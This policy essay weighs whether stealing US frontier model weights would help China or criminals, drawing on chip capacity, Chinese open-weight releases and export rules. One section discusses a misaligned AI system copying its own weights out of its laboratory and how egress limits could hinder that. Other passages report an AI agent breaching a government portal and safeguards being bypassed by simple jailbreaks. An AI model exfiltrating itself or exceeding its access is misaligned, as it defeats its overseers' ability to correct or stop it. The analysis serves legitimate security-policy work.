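Liang's best-known complaint, that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips and could get only 16,000, concerned training. Someone who steals a trained model skips most of that work. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds that Huawei's chips are much better suited to running models than to training them. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips does the work of three to five Huawei chips when running a model, and of eight to ten when training one. The gap is smaller for running a model because much of the time is spent moving numbers in and out of memory, where Huawei is less far behind. Training depends more on raw calculation and constant communication between chips.

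Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Huawei chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, including input. DeepSeek's paying customers need roughly 3 to 10 trillion a day, so those chips could meet much of that demand, especially with a smaller model.

Training is much slower. By Cunningham's estimate, 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips would need about 49 days for the final training run of a model like Kimi K3, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. At the Huawei chips' rate, Liang's 16,000 chips would need about five months. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop the model, which also includes experiments and later training.

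China's chip shortage therefore makes a stolen model more attractive as a substitute for training, and the third premise is stronger than Liang's figures first suggest. A small group of spies or hackers would need very few chips to run the model. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. The best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 has 144 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could hold it. A practical installation needs more, because the chips also have to store conversations and answer at a reasonable speed.

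American models may take more computing power to run. According to the minutes that Zhang describes, Liang said that the largest models use about 800 billion weights for each token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. If Liang is right, such a model needs about eight times as much calculation per token as Kimi K3, and a given number of chips could run far fewer copies of it. But he has no access to the closed models, so his figure is a guess. A thief might also have to convert the model to run on different hardware. Huawei's older 910C chip, for example, does not directly support FP8, the compact number format in which DeepSeek trains its models, so DeepSeek has had to convert them to another format to run them on that chip.

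Moonshot had a good model in Kimi K3 but too few chips to serve it. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because it could not meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let companies elsewhere run Kimi K3 on their own chips. A thief who wanted to keep a stolen model secret could not get around a chip shortage this way.

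### How long the American lead in chips might last

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will probably produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei had to rely only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China supplies in 2028, its output would rise only to about 11 percent of Nvidia's. As Chinese memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's chips becomes the larger problem. Epoch AI expects them to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

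Liang was similarly pessimistic in the leaked comments, according to Transformer. He called Huawei's lack of capacity "basically unsolvable" for now and expected it to last at least three years. He was more hopeful about DeepSeek's own supply, and told investors that Huawei might start delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong post, gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030, when China may have mastered the most advanced chip-making machines and American data centers may be short of electricity. That is one person's guess, but few of the forecasts of a lasting American lead extend beyond 2030.

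Washington could also choose to give up part of the lead by allowing chip exports. Exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these exports would more than double the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. Exports on this scale have not happened, partly because Beijing told its companies to hold off after Washington approved H200 sales in January, 80,000 Hours reports.

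If Greenblatt and Heim are right about the importance of chips, a sale on that scale would do more to help China overtake the United States than the theft of an ordinary model, whose value fades within months.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The best argument that a theft could be decisive concerns a model that can do AI research. Such a model helps its owner build a better one, which is then even better at AI research. A lead of a few months could therefore grow into a large difference in capability.

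Suppose the United States leads by six months and an American laboratory builds a model that triples the speed of its research. Chinese laboratories, still working at the ordinary speed, take six months to build an equivalent. In that time the American laboratory makes progress that would take 18 months at the ordinary speed, so its lead, measured at that speed, has tripled.

If China steals the model on the first day and takes two months to adapt it, it has four of the six months left to use it. The table shows how far each country has progressed beyond the stolen model at the end of the six months, measured in ordinary months. In the last row, China has the model but too few chips to get more than half the American speed from it.

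| Research speed | Theft | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary for both | No | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ordinary for both | Yes | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Threefold for America | No | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Threefold for both | Yes | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Threefold for America, 1.5-fold for China | Yes | 18 | 6 | 12 |

At the ordinary speed of research, the theft saves China four months of progress. If research runs three times as fast in both countries, it saves 12 months and does three times as much damage to the American lead. A lead of a few months can therefore become very valuable, which is the strongest reason to guard a model of this kind much more carefully than today's chatbots.

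Chips matter here too, because AI researchers need to run experiments. Let w be the share of research time that a laboratory spends waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster and the waiting stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / 10)

Greenblatt's first stage, in which AI speeds up research labor tenfold, could mean much less than tenfold progress. A laboratory that waits 25 percent of the time would become about three times as fast, while one that waits 63 percent of the time would become only 1.5 times as fast with the same model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving customers, so even a company with 1.74 million H100-equivalents uses a great many of them for research.

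China still trails in every row of the table. To overtake America, it would have to do research faster than the Americans while using the same model. If it worked at four times the ordinary speed and America at three, it would catch up after eight months. This is unlikely because China has fewer chips, unless Beijing pooled them while America's stayed divided among competing companies and their customers.

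The United States is therefore more likely than China to gain a decisive advantage in such a race, and a theft would be more likely to deny it that advantage than to give one to China. Transformer suggests that self-improving AI could turn a short-term lead in computing power into a permanent one. Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which a stolen model wipes out the American lead, is more plausible than an outright Chinese win.

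The table also assumes that the faster research continues. If each new advance is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down and the follower can catch up. Further thefts would also help China, but if better security prevented them, China would have to build later models with its own chips.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

By 2026, AI-assisted research had become a priority at American companies. In July, Transformer reported that OpenAI planned to run an automated research "intern" later that year on about eight times as much effective computing power as DeepSeek had in total. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is evidence that AI usefully helps with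 parts of the research, but people at OpenAI still set the priorities. Help Net Security also reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

Anthropic's internal work with Model 2 is another example. The minutes Zhang describes include a "self-evolving" stage in DeepSeek's plans, so the idea is not confined to the United States. None of this shows how much faster research is going overall, because a laboratory can write code several times faster and still wait just as long for its experiments.

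The capability gap in months is a poor test of whether acceleration has begun. In the example without a theft, Chinese laboratories still reach each American milestone six months late after American research has tripled in speed, provided that they get the same speed-up when they reach the research model. The difference in capability triples, however, so a growing difference in test scores would be a better sign. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index doubled between June and November 2026, which is consistent with acceleration but not good evidence for it, because the index's new method and the tighter limits on distillation and rented chips may explain the change.

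### If adoption decides

Heim's argument suggests a slower race, won by the country that puts AI to work most widely. Companies need time to reorganise their work, connect AI to their own data and train their staff, and they need enough computing power for everyone who wants to use AI. A model that is six months ahead makes little difference to a company that takes years to make full use of any model.

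China would then gain little from a theft, because it already has capable models. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI. Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese AI, since many of the models are free to download. But a stolen model would not give these companies more chips, and they could not openly advertise it to customers abroad.

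The two views lead to different advice about what to guard. If a decisive advantage comes from adoption, the theft of almost any single model is a temporary setback, and the United States should worry more about chips, electricity and how quickly its companies use AI. If it comes from accelerating AI research, the weights of the first models that can do most of that research are worth protecting at great expense, even from a rival only months behind. For the models on sale today, the 2026 evidence fits the adoption view better, but it cannot rule out a rapid acceleration within the next few years.

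## Competitive and open are two different conditions

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI have built models that come close to the American frontier, and they have also published the weights. These two facts affect different arguments, though people often treat them as one. The strength of the models affects the national-lead rationale, because the Chinese government benefits from a strong Chinese model and has less reason to steal an American one, whether or not anyone else can download the Chinese model. Publishing the weights mainly affects the safety rationale, because it also gives the models to criminals and small states that could never have trained them.

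A model can be competitive or open without being both. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing its weights. Alibaba says the model rivals those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The four cases

Suppose the Chinese state steals a newly released American model, takes two months to get it running, and then loses control of the copy. How much the state gains depends on how far the best Chinese model trails the American one, while how much criminals and small states gain depends on how far the best downloadable model from any country trails it.

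The table assumes, for illustration, that competitive Chinese models are 4 months behind, lagging ones are 12 months behind, and the best open models from other countries are 18 months behind. Each gain is the relevant lag minus the 2-month delay.

| Chinese models | What the theft adds for the Chinese state | What a leak adds for criminals and small states |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive and open (roughly the present) | 2 months | 2 months |
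| Competitive and closed | 2 months | 16 months |
| Lagging and open | 10 months | 10 months |
| Lagging and closed | 10 months | 16 months |

The state gains the same amount whether Chinese models are open or closed. For criminals and small states, openness matters a lot when Chinese models are competitive and less when they lag. In early 2024, when Meta's Llama led the open models, a Chinese decision to stop publishing weights would have made little difference to criminals and small states. If the thief takes a model three months before its release, every figure in the table rises by three months.

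The right-hand column probably overstates what small criminal groups would gain. Hosting companies legally rent out open models at low prices, so users don't need their own AI chips. Few of those companies would risk offering a stolen American model, so most users would need suitable hardware of their own to run one. A small state could afford the hardware more easily than a gang could.

### What published weights reveal about the gap

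Openness also makes the gap easier to measure. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented servers and keep its test questions private. With a closed model, testers have to send their questions to the developer, who could save them for training or recognise the test and change how the model responds. Testers also cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards to see what it could do without them.

Kimi K3 was at first available only through Moonshot's servers, which limited the tests that UK AISI and CAISI could run. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights on July 27, eleven days after the announcement. Evaluators could then test the model without Moonshot's servers.

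American laboratories can study the published models too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that an open-weight release shows a model's structure. If the best Chinese models were closed, estimates of the American lead and claims about the value of a theft would be less certain.

### Xi's speech and Webster's reading of it

Xi Jinping addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He told the audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes this encouragement as unconditional.

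Graham Webster, who writes about Chinese technology policy, disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). He notes that the first of Xi's four main points about international AI development was openness, and the second was to "ensure security and controllability". Xi also ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The widely noticed phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

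The speech and the behaviour of the Chinese bureaucracy both support Webster's reading better than the other one. Homeland Security News Wire itself reports that the planning ministry tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that the standards body began drafting rules for how companies release open models.

Webster also infers that Chinese officials did not consider the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 unacceptable, since the government could have stopped the releases and did not. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state monitors Chinese platforms closely and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks hacking that threatens Chinese interests is a more plausible reason for a crackdown.

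When Webster published his essay on August 17, he could cite American and British tests in which Chinese models were well behind in hacking. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 three days earlier, and it released the model's weights on August 28. Beijing allowed the release even though Z.ai had advertised the model's skill at finding software flaws.

### Restrictions that Beijing has considered

Nine days before Xi's speech, The Straits Times published a Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), on a month of talks between the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open and unreleased ones. Chinese officials were worried about stolen models too, and had discussed making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under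 China's national security law.

The report relied on three anonymous sources, who did not know when or whether limits would come. It also described a May meeting of Chinese legal experts who had proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China.

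A formal proposal followed on October 16. The Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model that had reached this level. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
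- It has at least two trillion parameters, a count that is roughly the number of its weights. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both qualify.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. The draft does not say whose ranking counts.

GLM-5.3 has only about 744 billion parameters, but it ranked eighth on the Artificial Analysis index in August, so a similar new model could still need a licence.

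The draft is milder than the tests suggest. In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, with approval almost as soon as a company reports one. The controls would not cover technology already public, or foreign customers' use of a model through an app or programming interface. But companies would still need a licence for open-source releases, so Beijing could stop one by changing how it handles applications, without writing a new law.

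The proposal also applies mainly to competitive models. The ministry said it would remove outdated technology from the list over time. China could therefore publish its models only after better ones had replaced them, leaving everyone else with open models that lag behind the state's competitive closed ones.

The rules were still a draft in late November, and Akin considered their scope unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). But one part took effect at once. Exporters must register the listed technologies with the ministry before sending them abroad, which includes licensing model weights to foreign users, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

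On October 22 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing, as ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports. The Chinese government was still letting companies release models openly, at least if they registered first.

### What the companies have done

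Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 without any such rule. When it announced the model on August 14, it said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. According to CNA, it planned to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai also alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it released the weights.

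This gave those organisations two weeks to repair weaknesses before attackers had the model, which is very little time. *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (IlSoftware.it, 2026) quotes Z.ai's own count of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

Publication also removed much of the control that Z.ai had planned, since the company cannot screen requests on someone else's computer. The licence for *GLM-5.3* requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement does not apply to a hacker who runs it privately. The delay is better evidence of Z.ai's concern about the danger than of any large reduction in it. Z.ai had taken part in the ministry's talks, so official pressure may have played a role, but the company presented the assessment as its own precaution.

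Tencent and Moonshot instead reduced the offensive hacking ability of their newest models, Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, before release, according to Ding and Anderson. The October draft would ban exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and government networks, so the companies had a legal reason as well as a safety reason. Reducing this ability makes a model safer to publish but less useful to Chinese intelligence, which might then want American weights for hacking even if the two countries' models were equally good at everything else. Chinese intelligence would not have that reason if the companies kept full versions for the state.

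Alibaba has come closest to turning away from openness. In August it launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights a week later, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). Qwen4-Max is the same size, but Alibaba kept it closed. The timing is consistent with a response to the October draft, but Alibaba had also kept the earlier Qwen3-Max closed, and its cloud business could profit from selling access. It promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models soon.

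Other Chinese companies still have good reasons to publish their weights, since doing so attracts users abroad and they are short of chips to run the models themselves. Publishing also gives China influence. Sharma argues that countries which build on Chinese models come to depend on the next release more than on the weights they already have. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3. Beijing would lose some of this influence if it stopped publication, but it could use the threat of stopping as leverage.

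### Whether Chinese models will stay competitive

It is also uncertain whether Chinese models will stay competitive. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations thought its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to become a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad.

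That depends on how Washington applies a rule that took effect on November 19. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some overseas data centres already serving Chinese companies need permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, and that American officials will decide case by case. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese alternatives, and Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether these can sustain long training runs.

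### What a turn to closed models would change

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the national-lead rationale would stay much the same at first, because the Chinese state would still have those models. The rationale might become somewhat stronger over time. Chinese laboratories learn from one another's published work, so secrecy could slow them down and widen the American lead, which would make American weights more worth stealing.

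The safety rationale would become much stronger, though only gradually, since nobody can recall the models that are already public. With the numbers used for the table, the best public model would be 4 months behind on the day publication stopped. After t months:

lag of the best public model = 4 + t, up to a maximum of 18

After six months the lag would be 10 months, and after 14 months it would be 18. At that point, the best open models from other countries would match the last Chinese ones. Until then, a leaked American model would become more valuable each month to people who could not build their own. Smaller open models, such as those Alibaba has promised, would slow this process.

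Closed Chinese models would also be new targets for thieves. If a Chinese laboratory had a model only four months behind the frontier and guarded it badly, criminals could steal that model instead of an American one. Guarding American weights would then protect the public only to the extent that Chinese laboratories guarded theirs.

American limits on chip exports and American companies' defences against distillation tend to make Chinese models lag, and Beijing's draft controls could mean that fewer of them are open. If Chinese models became both lagging and closed, American weights would be more valuable to the Chinese state and to everyone else than they are now.

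## Whether the safety reasons for guarding weights survive

People who want to guard model weights for safety reasons are afraid of what an uncontrolled copy could do, whichever country is ahead. They have four separate arguments:

1. **Misuse.** A stolen copy may leak to criminals or terrorists, and its owner can no longer watch how people use it or take it back.
2. **Careless use.** The thief may run a powerful model with fewer precautions than its developer would take.
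3. **Time for caution.** A developer with a lead can slow down to make its next model safe, and a theft removes that time.
4. **Escape.** A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might copy its own weights out of the laboratory.

Guarding weights to gain time for caution works only if the United States is ahead of China. The danger of a model escaping has nothing to do with China. The arguments about misuse and careless use depend on which models people can already get without stealing them. Open releases weaken the argument about misuse, and strong Chinese models weaken the argument about careless use by China, even if nobody else can download them.

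### Misuse of a leaked copy

A leak, like an open release, permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. UK AISI counts this loss of control among the main risks of publishing weights. Z.ai accepts this point even though it publishes frontier weights itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, states that after release a developer cannot see patterns of abuse or trace a harmful use to its source. Someone who has removed a model's safeguards can also share the altered copy, so most of its users do not need the skill to alter it themselves.

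However, in the same framework, Tse and colleagues think the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and modify. The same is probably true of a leaked American model, unless such an attacker sold access to others.

The safety reasons for guarding weights depend on the leaked model having dangerous abilities that no downloadable model has, not on the United States being ahead of China. The strongest objection is therefore that guarding a closed model prevents little once a comparable one is public, because a criminal can download the public one instead.

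Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminal hacking is an economy of specialists who sell stolen access, move money and trade in tools, and that most of it does not depend on any single difficult task. An AI agent that helps with many of these tasks could change the whole business, especially if criminals can run it privately. If he is right, a good model that nobody can monitor may help criminals more than an excellent model that few people can use.

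### What the defenders' head start achieved

Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 allow a partial test of the objection. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to vetted organisations, which used it to look for software weaknesses through a programme called Project Glasswing. On August 28, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly tied with Mythos Preview in Anthropic's browser tests. The defenders' head start, the time vetted users have to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same dangerous capability, therefore lasted nearly five months.

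Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts but failed against safeguarded Claude models.

The figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities comes from Anthropic's account of its own programme, and it counts discoveries rather than repairs. Some of the vulnerabilities would have come to light anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security company Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. If other tools could find the flaws, attackers could have found some of them too, and for those flaws the real head start was shorter than the dates suggest.

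How much a head start achieves depends on how long repairs take. If defenders find flaws at a steady rate, then:

flaws repaired in time = flaws found per month × (head start − months needed for a repair)

Suppose defenders have a five-month head start, find 2,000 flaws a month, and need three months to write, test and install each repair. By the end they have found 10,000 flaws but repaired only the 4,000 they found in the first two months. If the model leaks after three months, they have repaired none. With a sixth month, they repair 6,000. In this example, cutting the head start short reduces the number of finished repairs by a larger share than it reduces the time.

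Weight security protected only part of this head start. A thief who started on the day of the announcement and needed two months to steal the model and get it running would have been ready in early June. If the copy had then leaked to criminals, the head start would have ended almost three months early. A state that kept the copy to itself would not have ended the head start against criminals, but it could have attacked flaws that defenders had not yet repaired.

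After August 28, keeping Mythos Preview secret did much less to deny attackers these hacking abilities. But GLM-5.3 still trailed the newer Mythos 5 in turning flaws into working attacks, according to Z.ai's own unverified figures, which Baptista and Chen report. A leak of Mythos 5 would therefore have given criminals a more capable model than they could download.

The objection is therefore correct about capabilities that are already public, which guarding weights does nothing to contain. Guarding weights delays the spread of the newest capabilities, and a developer can repeat the delay with each new model if it restricts access and prevents theft. The delay is short when open models follow quickly. Z.ai added a much shorter delay of its own by sharing GLM-5.3 with security partners for two weeks before release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the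 permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

### The South Korean bank breaches

It is less clear how much harm open models have done. In April, Lambert argued in *Interconnects* that the fear of an open-weight Mythos mixed together too many unknowns. According to the Donweb blog article *GLM-5.3*, he wrote on October 6, more than a month after that model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He considered this a reason to doubt calls to ban open models.

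The next day the American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on a series of attacks on South Korean banks. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that hackers had stolen data on more than 67,000 people from seven financial companies. Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank accounted for nearly all the victims. The data included income and loan limits, which could make later fraud more convincing, but the financial regulator saw no sign that thieves could use the data directly to make payments.

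CrowdStrike had found the attacker's records on open servers. The records showed that the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese-language program that uses outside language models to look for weaknesses in a network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In another session, the attacker asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*.

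This weakens Lambert's claim a little, since GLM-5.3 played some part in a damaging campaign. But the records do not show that the attacks needed GLM-5.3, or open weights at all. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* says that the attacker probably reached the DeepSeek model through a reseller or a relay service, which would not require downloading the model.

The attacker's identity is also uncertain. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but did not link the campaign to any known group. Before CrowdStrike's report, Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, had warned against using the tool's language as grounds for blaming China. He said in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) that anyone can download and modify Chinese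 models with weak safeguards.

South Korean officials were also cautious about the role of AI. President Lee Jae Myung spoke of signs that hackers had used it in some of the attacks, but Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* notes that the authorities had not established that AI carried them out. CrowdStrike's records are better evidence because they come from the attacker's own sessions. They show that AI helped, but not how much a skilled person would have achieved without it.

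Better protection of American weights would not have prevented these breaches. The attacker used models that were already available, including American ones. The attacker got in through poorly protected side systems, such as a service that let loan brokers check on applications and another that let bank employees work from their phones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reports that the authorities blamed weak authentication and companies that kept too much data. KB Kookmin Bank took nearly 68 hours to notice its breach.

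The case is weak evidence about the effects of a leaked frontier model, because the attacker did not have one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had warned a year earlier, in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), that the absence of catastrophic misuse does not prove open models are safe. They argued that because nobody systematically tracks what people do with published weights, the world might learn that a model was too dangerous only after its release. Lambert's observation covered less than six weeks of GLM-5.3's availability, and banks and other companies can take a long time to discover an attack and longer to identify the attacker's tools.

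### Careless use by the thief

A thief who takes only a model's weights does not get the laboratory's safety test results, its record of odd behaviour during training, or the software that monitors the model in use. A secret copy would also lack the main safety benefit of open release, because outside researchers could not examine it and report its faults.

The thief would probably also have to alter the model to suit new hardware or new tasks. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues say standard tests often miss such damage. An intelligence service could therefore make a stolen model less safe without intending to or noticing.

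It is harder to show that a Chinese thief would be more careless than an American owner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, and called its safeguards and security mixed overall. But Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 for safety work, and Tencent and Moonshot removed some hacking ability from their newest models. American developers have also lost control of their systems. The Business Times cites an Australian statement that an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into a government health statistics portal in June 2026.

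The argument does not strictly need a careless thief, because every additional organisation that runs a dangerous model is another place where something can go wrong. If each operator has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and the chances are independent, then the chance of at least one accident among n operators is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The risk is 5 percent with one operator and 9.75 percent with two. In this example, a theft nearly doubles the risk even if the thief is as careful as the owner.

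But China will become a second operator anyway when its own laboratories catch up. A theft only brings this forward, by ten months if China is 12 months behind and by two if it is four months behind, again allowing two months for the theft. The two months gained may also be more dangerous than the same period with a Chinese-built model, since Chinese engineers would understand their own model better. Still, the argument is much weaker when the gap is narrow, at least for models already on sale.

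The safety argument for guarding weights is stronger against thieves who could not build a comparable model. A small state might need years to train an equivalent of an unreleased American system, but stealing one would help it only if the system was better than the open-weight models it could already download.

### Time for caution

In AI 2027, the scenario in which China steals an American model, the theft later affects a decision about safety. The leading American company finds signs that its most advanced system is misaligned, and officials have to decide whether to stop using it while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, they keep using it and eventually lose control of AI. In the other, they slow down and replace it with a safer system.

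The argument assumes that a developer is more willing to slow down when its rivals are further behind. This is plausible, since a company that is 12 months ahead can spend six of them on safety and still be first. If China steals its model and gets it running in two months, the company has to spend less than two months on safety to stay first. Theft of a released model removes as much time for caution as it saves China, which is ten months when the gap is 12 months and two months when the gap is four. Both arguments assume that the United States leads. If that lead is now only a few months, a theft can remove only a few months of caution, or slightly more if the thief takes an unreleased model.

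A lead over China may not give a company much time to pause, because its nearest competitor is often American. Anthropic could be eight months ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still feel unable to pause for two months if it expected OpenAI to overtake it. Weight security does not relieve that pressure. A lead also doesn't make anyone safer if the company spends the extra months building a stronger model, which people mainly concerned with beating China might prefer.

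Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another way to gain time for caution in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. If American companies coordinated, they would not have to fear being overtaken by each other, but they could slow down only while China remained behind. If Chinese companies also took part, the agreement would provide the time for caution, and an American lead would no longer be necessary.

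Losing two months of lead still matters if some safety work needs a minimum amount of time, or if AI has greatly sped up research, as in the AI 2027 scenario. Otherwise, a narrow gap weakens the argument that a lead gives time for caution more directly than it weakens the other safety reasons for guarding weights.

### A system that copies its own weights

Developers increasingly let their AI systems write software, run programs and use other computers. A misaligned system with that access would not have to break into the laboratory, as a spy or a criminal would. It might try to send a copy of its weights to a machine its developer does not control. If it succeeded, the developer could no longer correct the copy or switch it off.

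Nobody knows how likely this is. Gekker and colleagues asked experts which areas of AI security offered the most benefit for the cost, and studying how advanced AI systems might attack the infrastructure that runs them came fifth. Mathematical proof that a system cannot take certain dangerous actions, such as sending out data without permission, came ninth in importance. These rankings show that some specialists think the problem deserves preparation, not how probable it is. The breach of the Australian portal shows that an AI agent can get into a computer system without authorization, but copying a frontier model out and keeping it running elsewhere would be much harder.

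This argument does not depend on how capable Chinese models are. An American system would be just as likely to escape if every Chinese laboratory closed or if Chinese models caught up completely. Chinese systems could escape too, so a narrow gap means that more laboratories have systems capable enough to worry about, and American security can protect only American systems.

Open releases do not settle the question either. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that loss of control is more likely when a model's weights are published than when they are kept closed. An escaped copy of an open model would add little risk, since anyone can already download the same file. Unreleased models are the ones that matter here, because they are more capable and developers are still learning to control them.

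Some security measures work against both thieves and misaligned models. A model like Kimi K3 takes up at least 2.8 terabytes, so a strict limit of 10 gigabytes a day on outgoing data would make the transfer take at least 280 days in either case. But vetting staff does nothing to stop a model from copying out its own weights, and the employees who would normally notice an intruder may be used to seeing the model's activity on their network.

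### Resilience and the need for delay

Some people who worry about dangerous AI doubt that keeping it out of the wrong hands deserves much effort. Helen Toner made a moderate version of this case in a 2025 essay. She argued that once one laboratory has reached a new capability, others can soon reproduce it at a lower cost, so attempts to prevent its spread will eventually fail. She called the time before the capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, and wanted governments and companies to use it to prepare.

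An article in Lawfare goes further and recommends preparing for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It says governments should focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies, because keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

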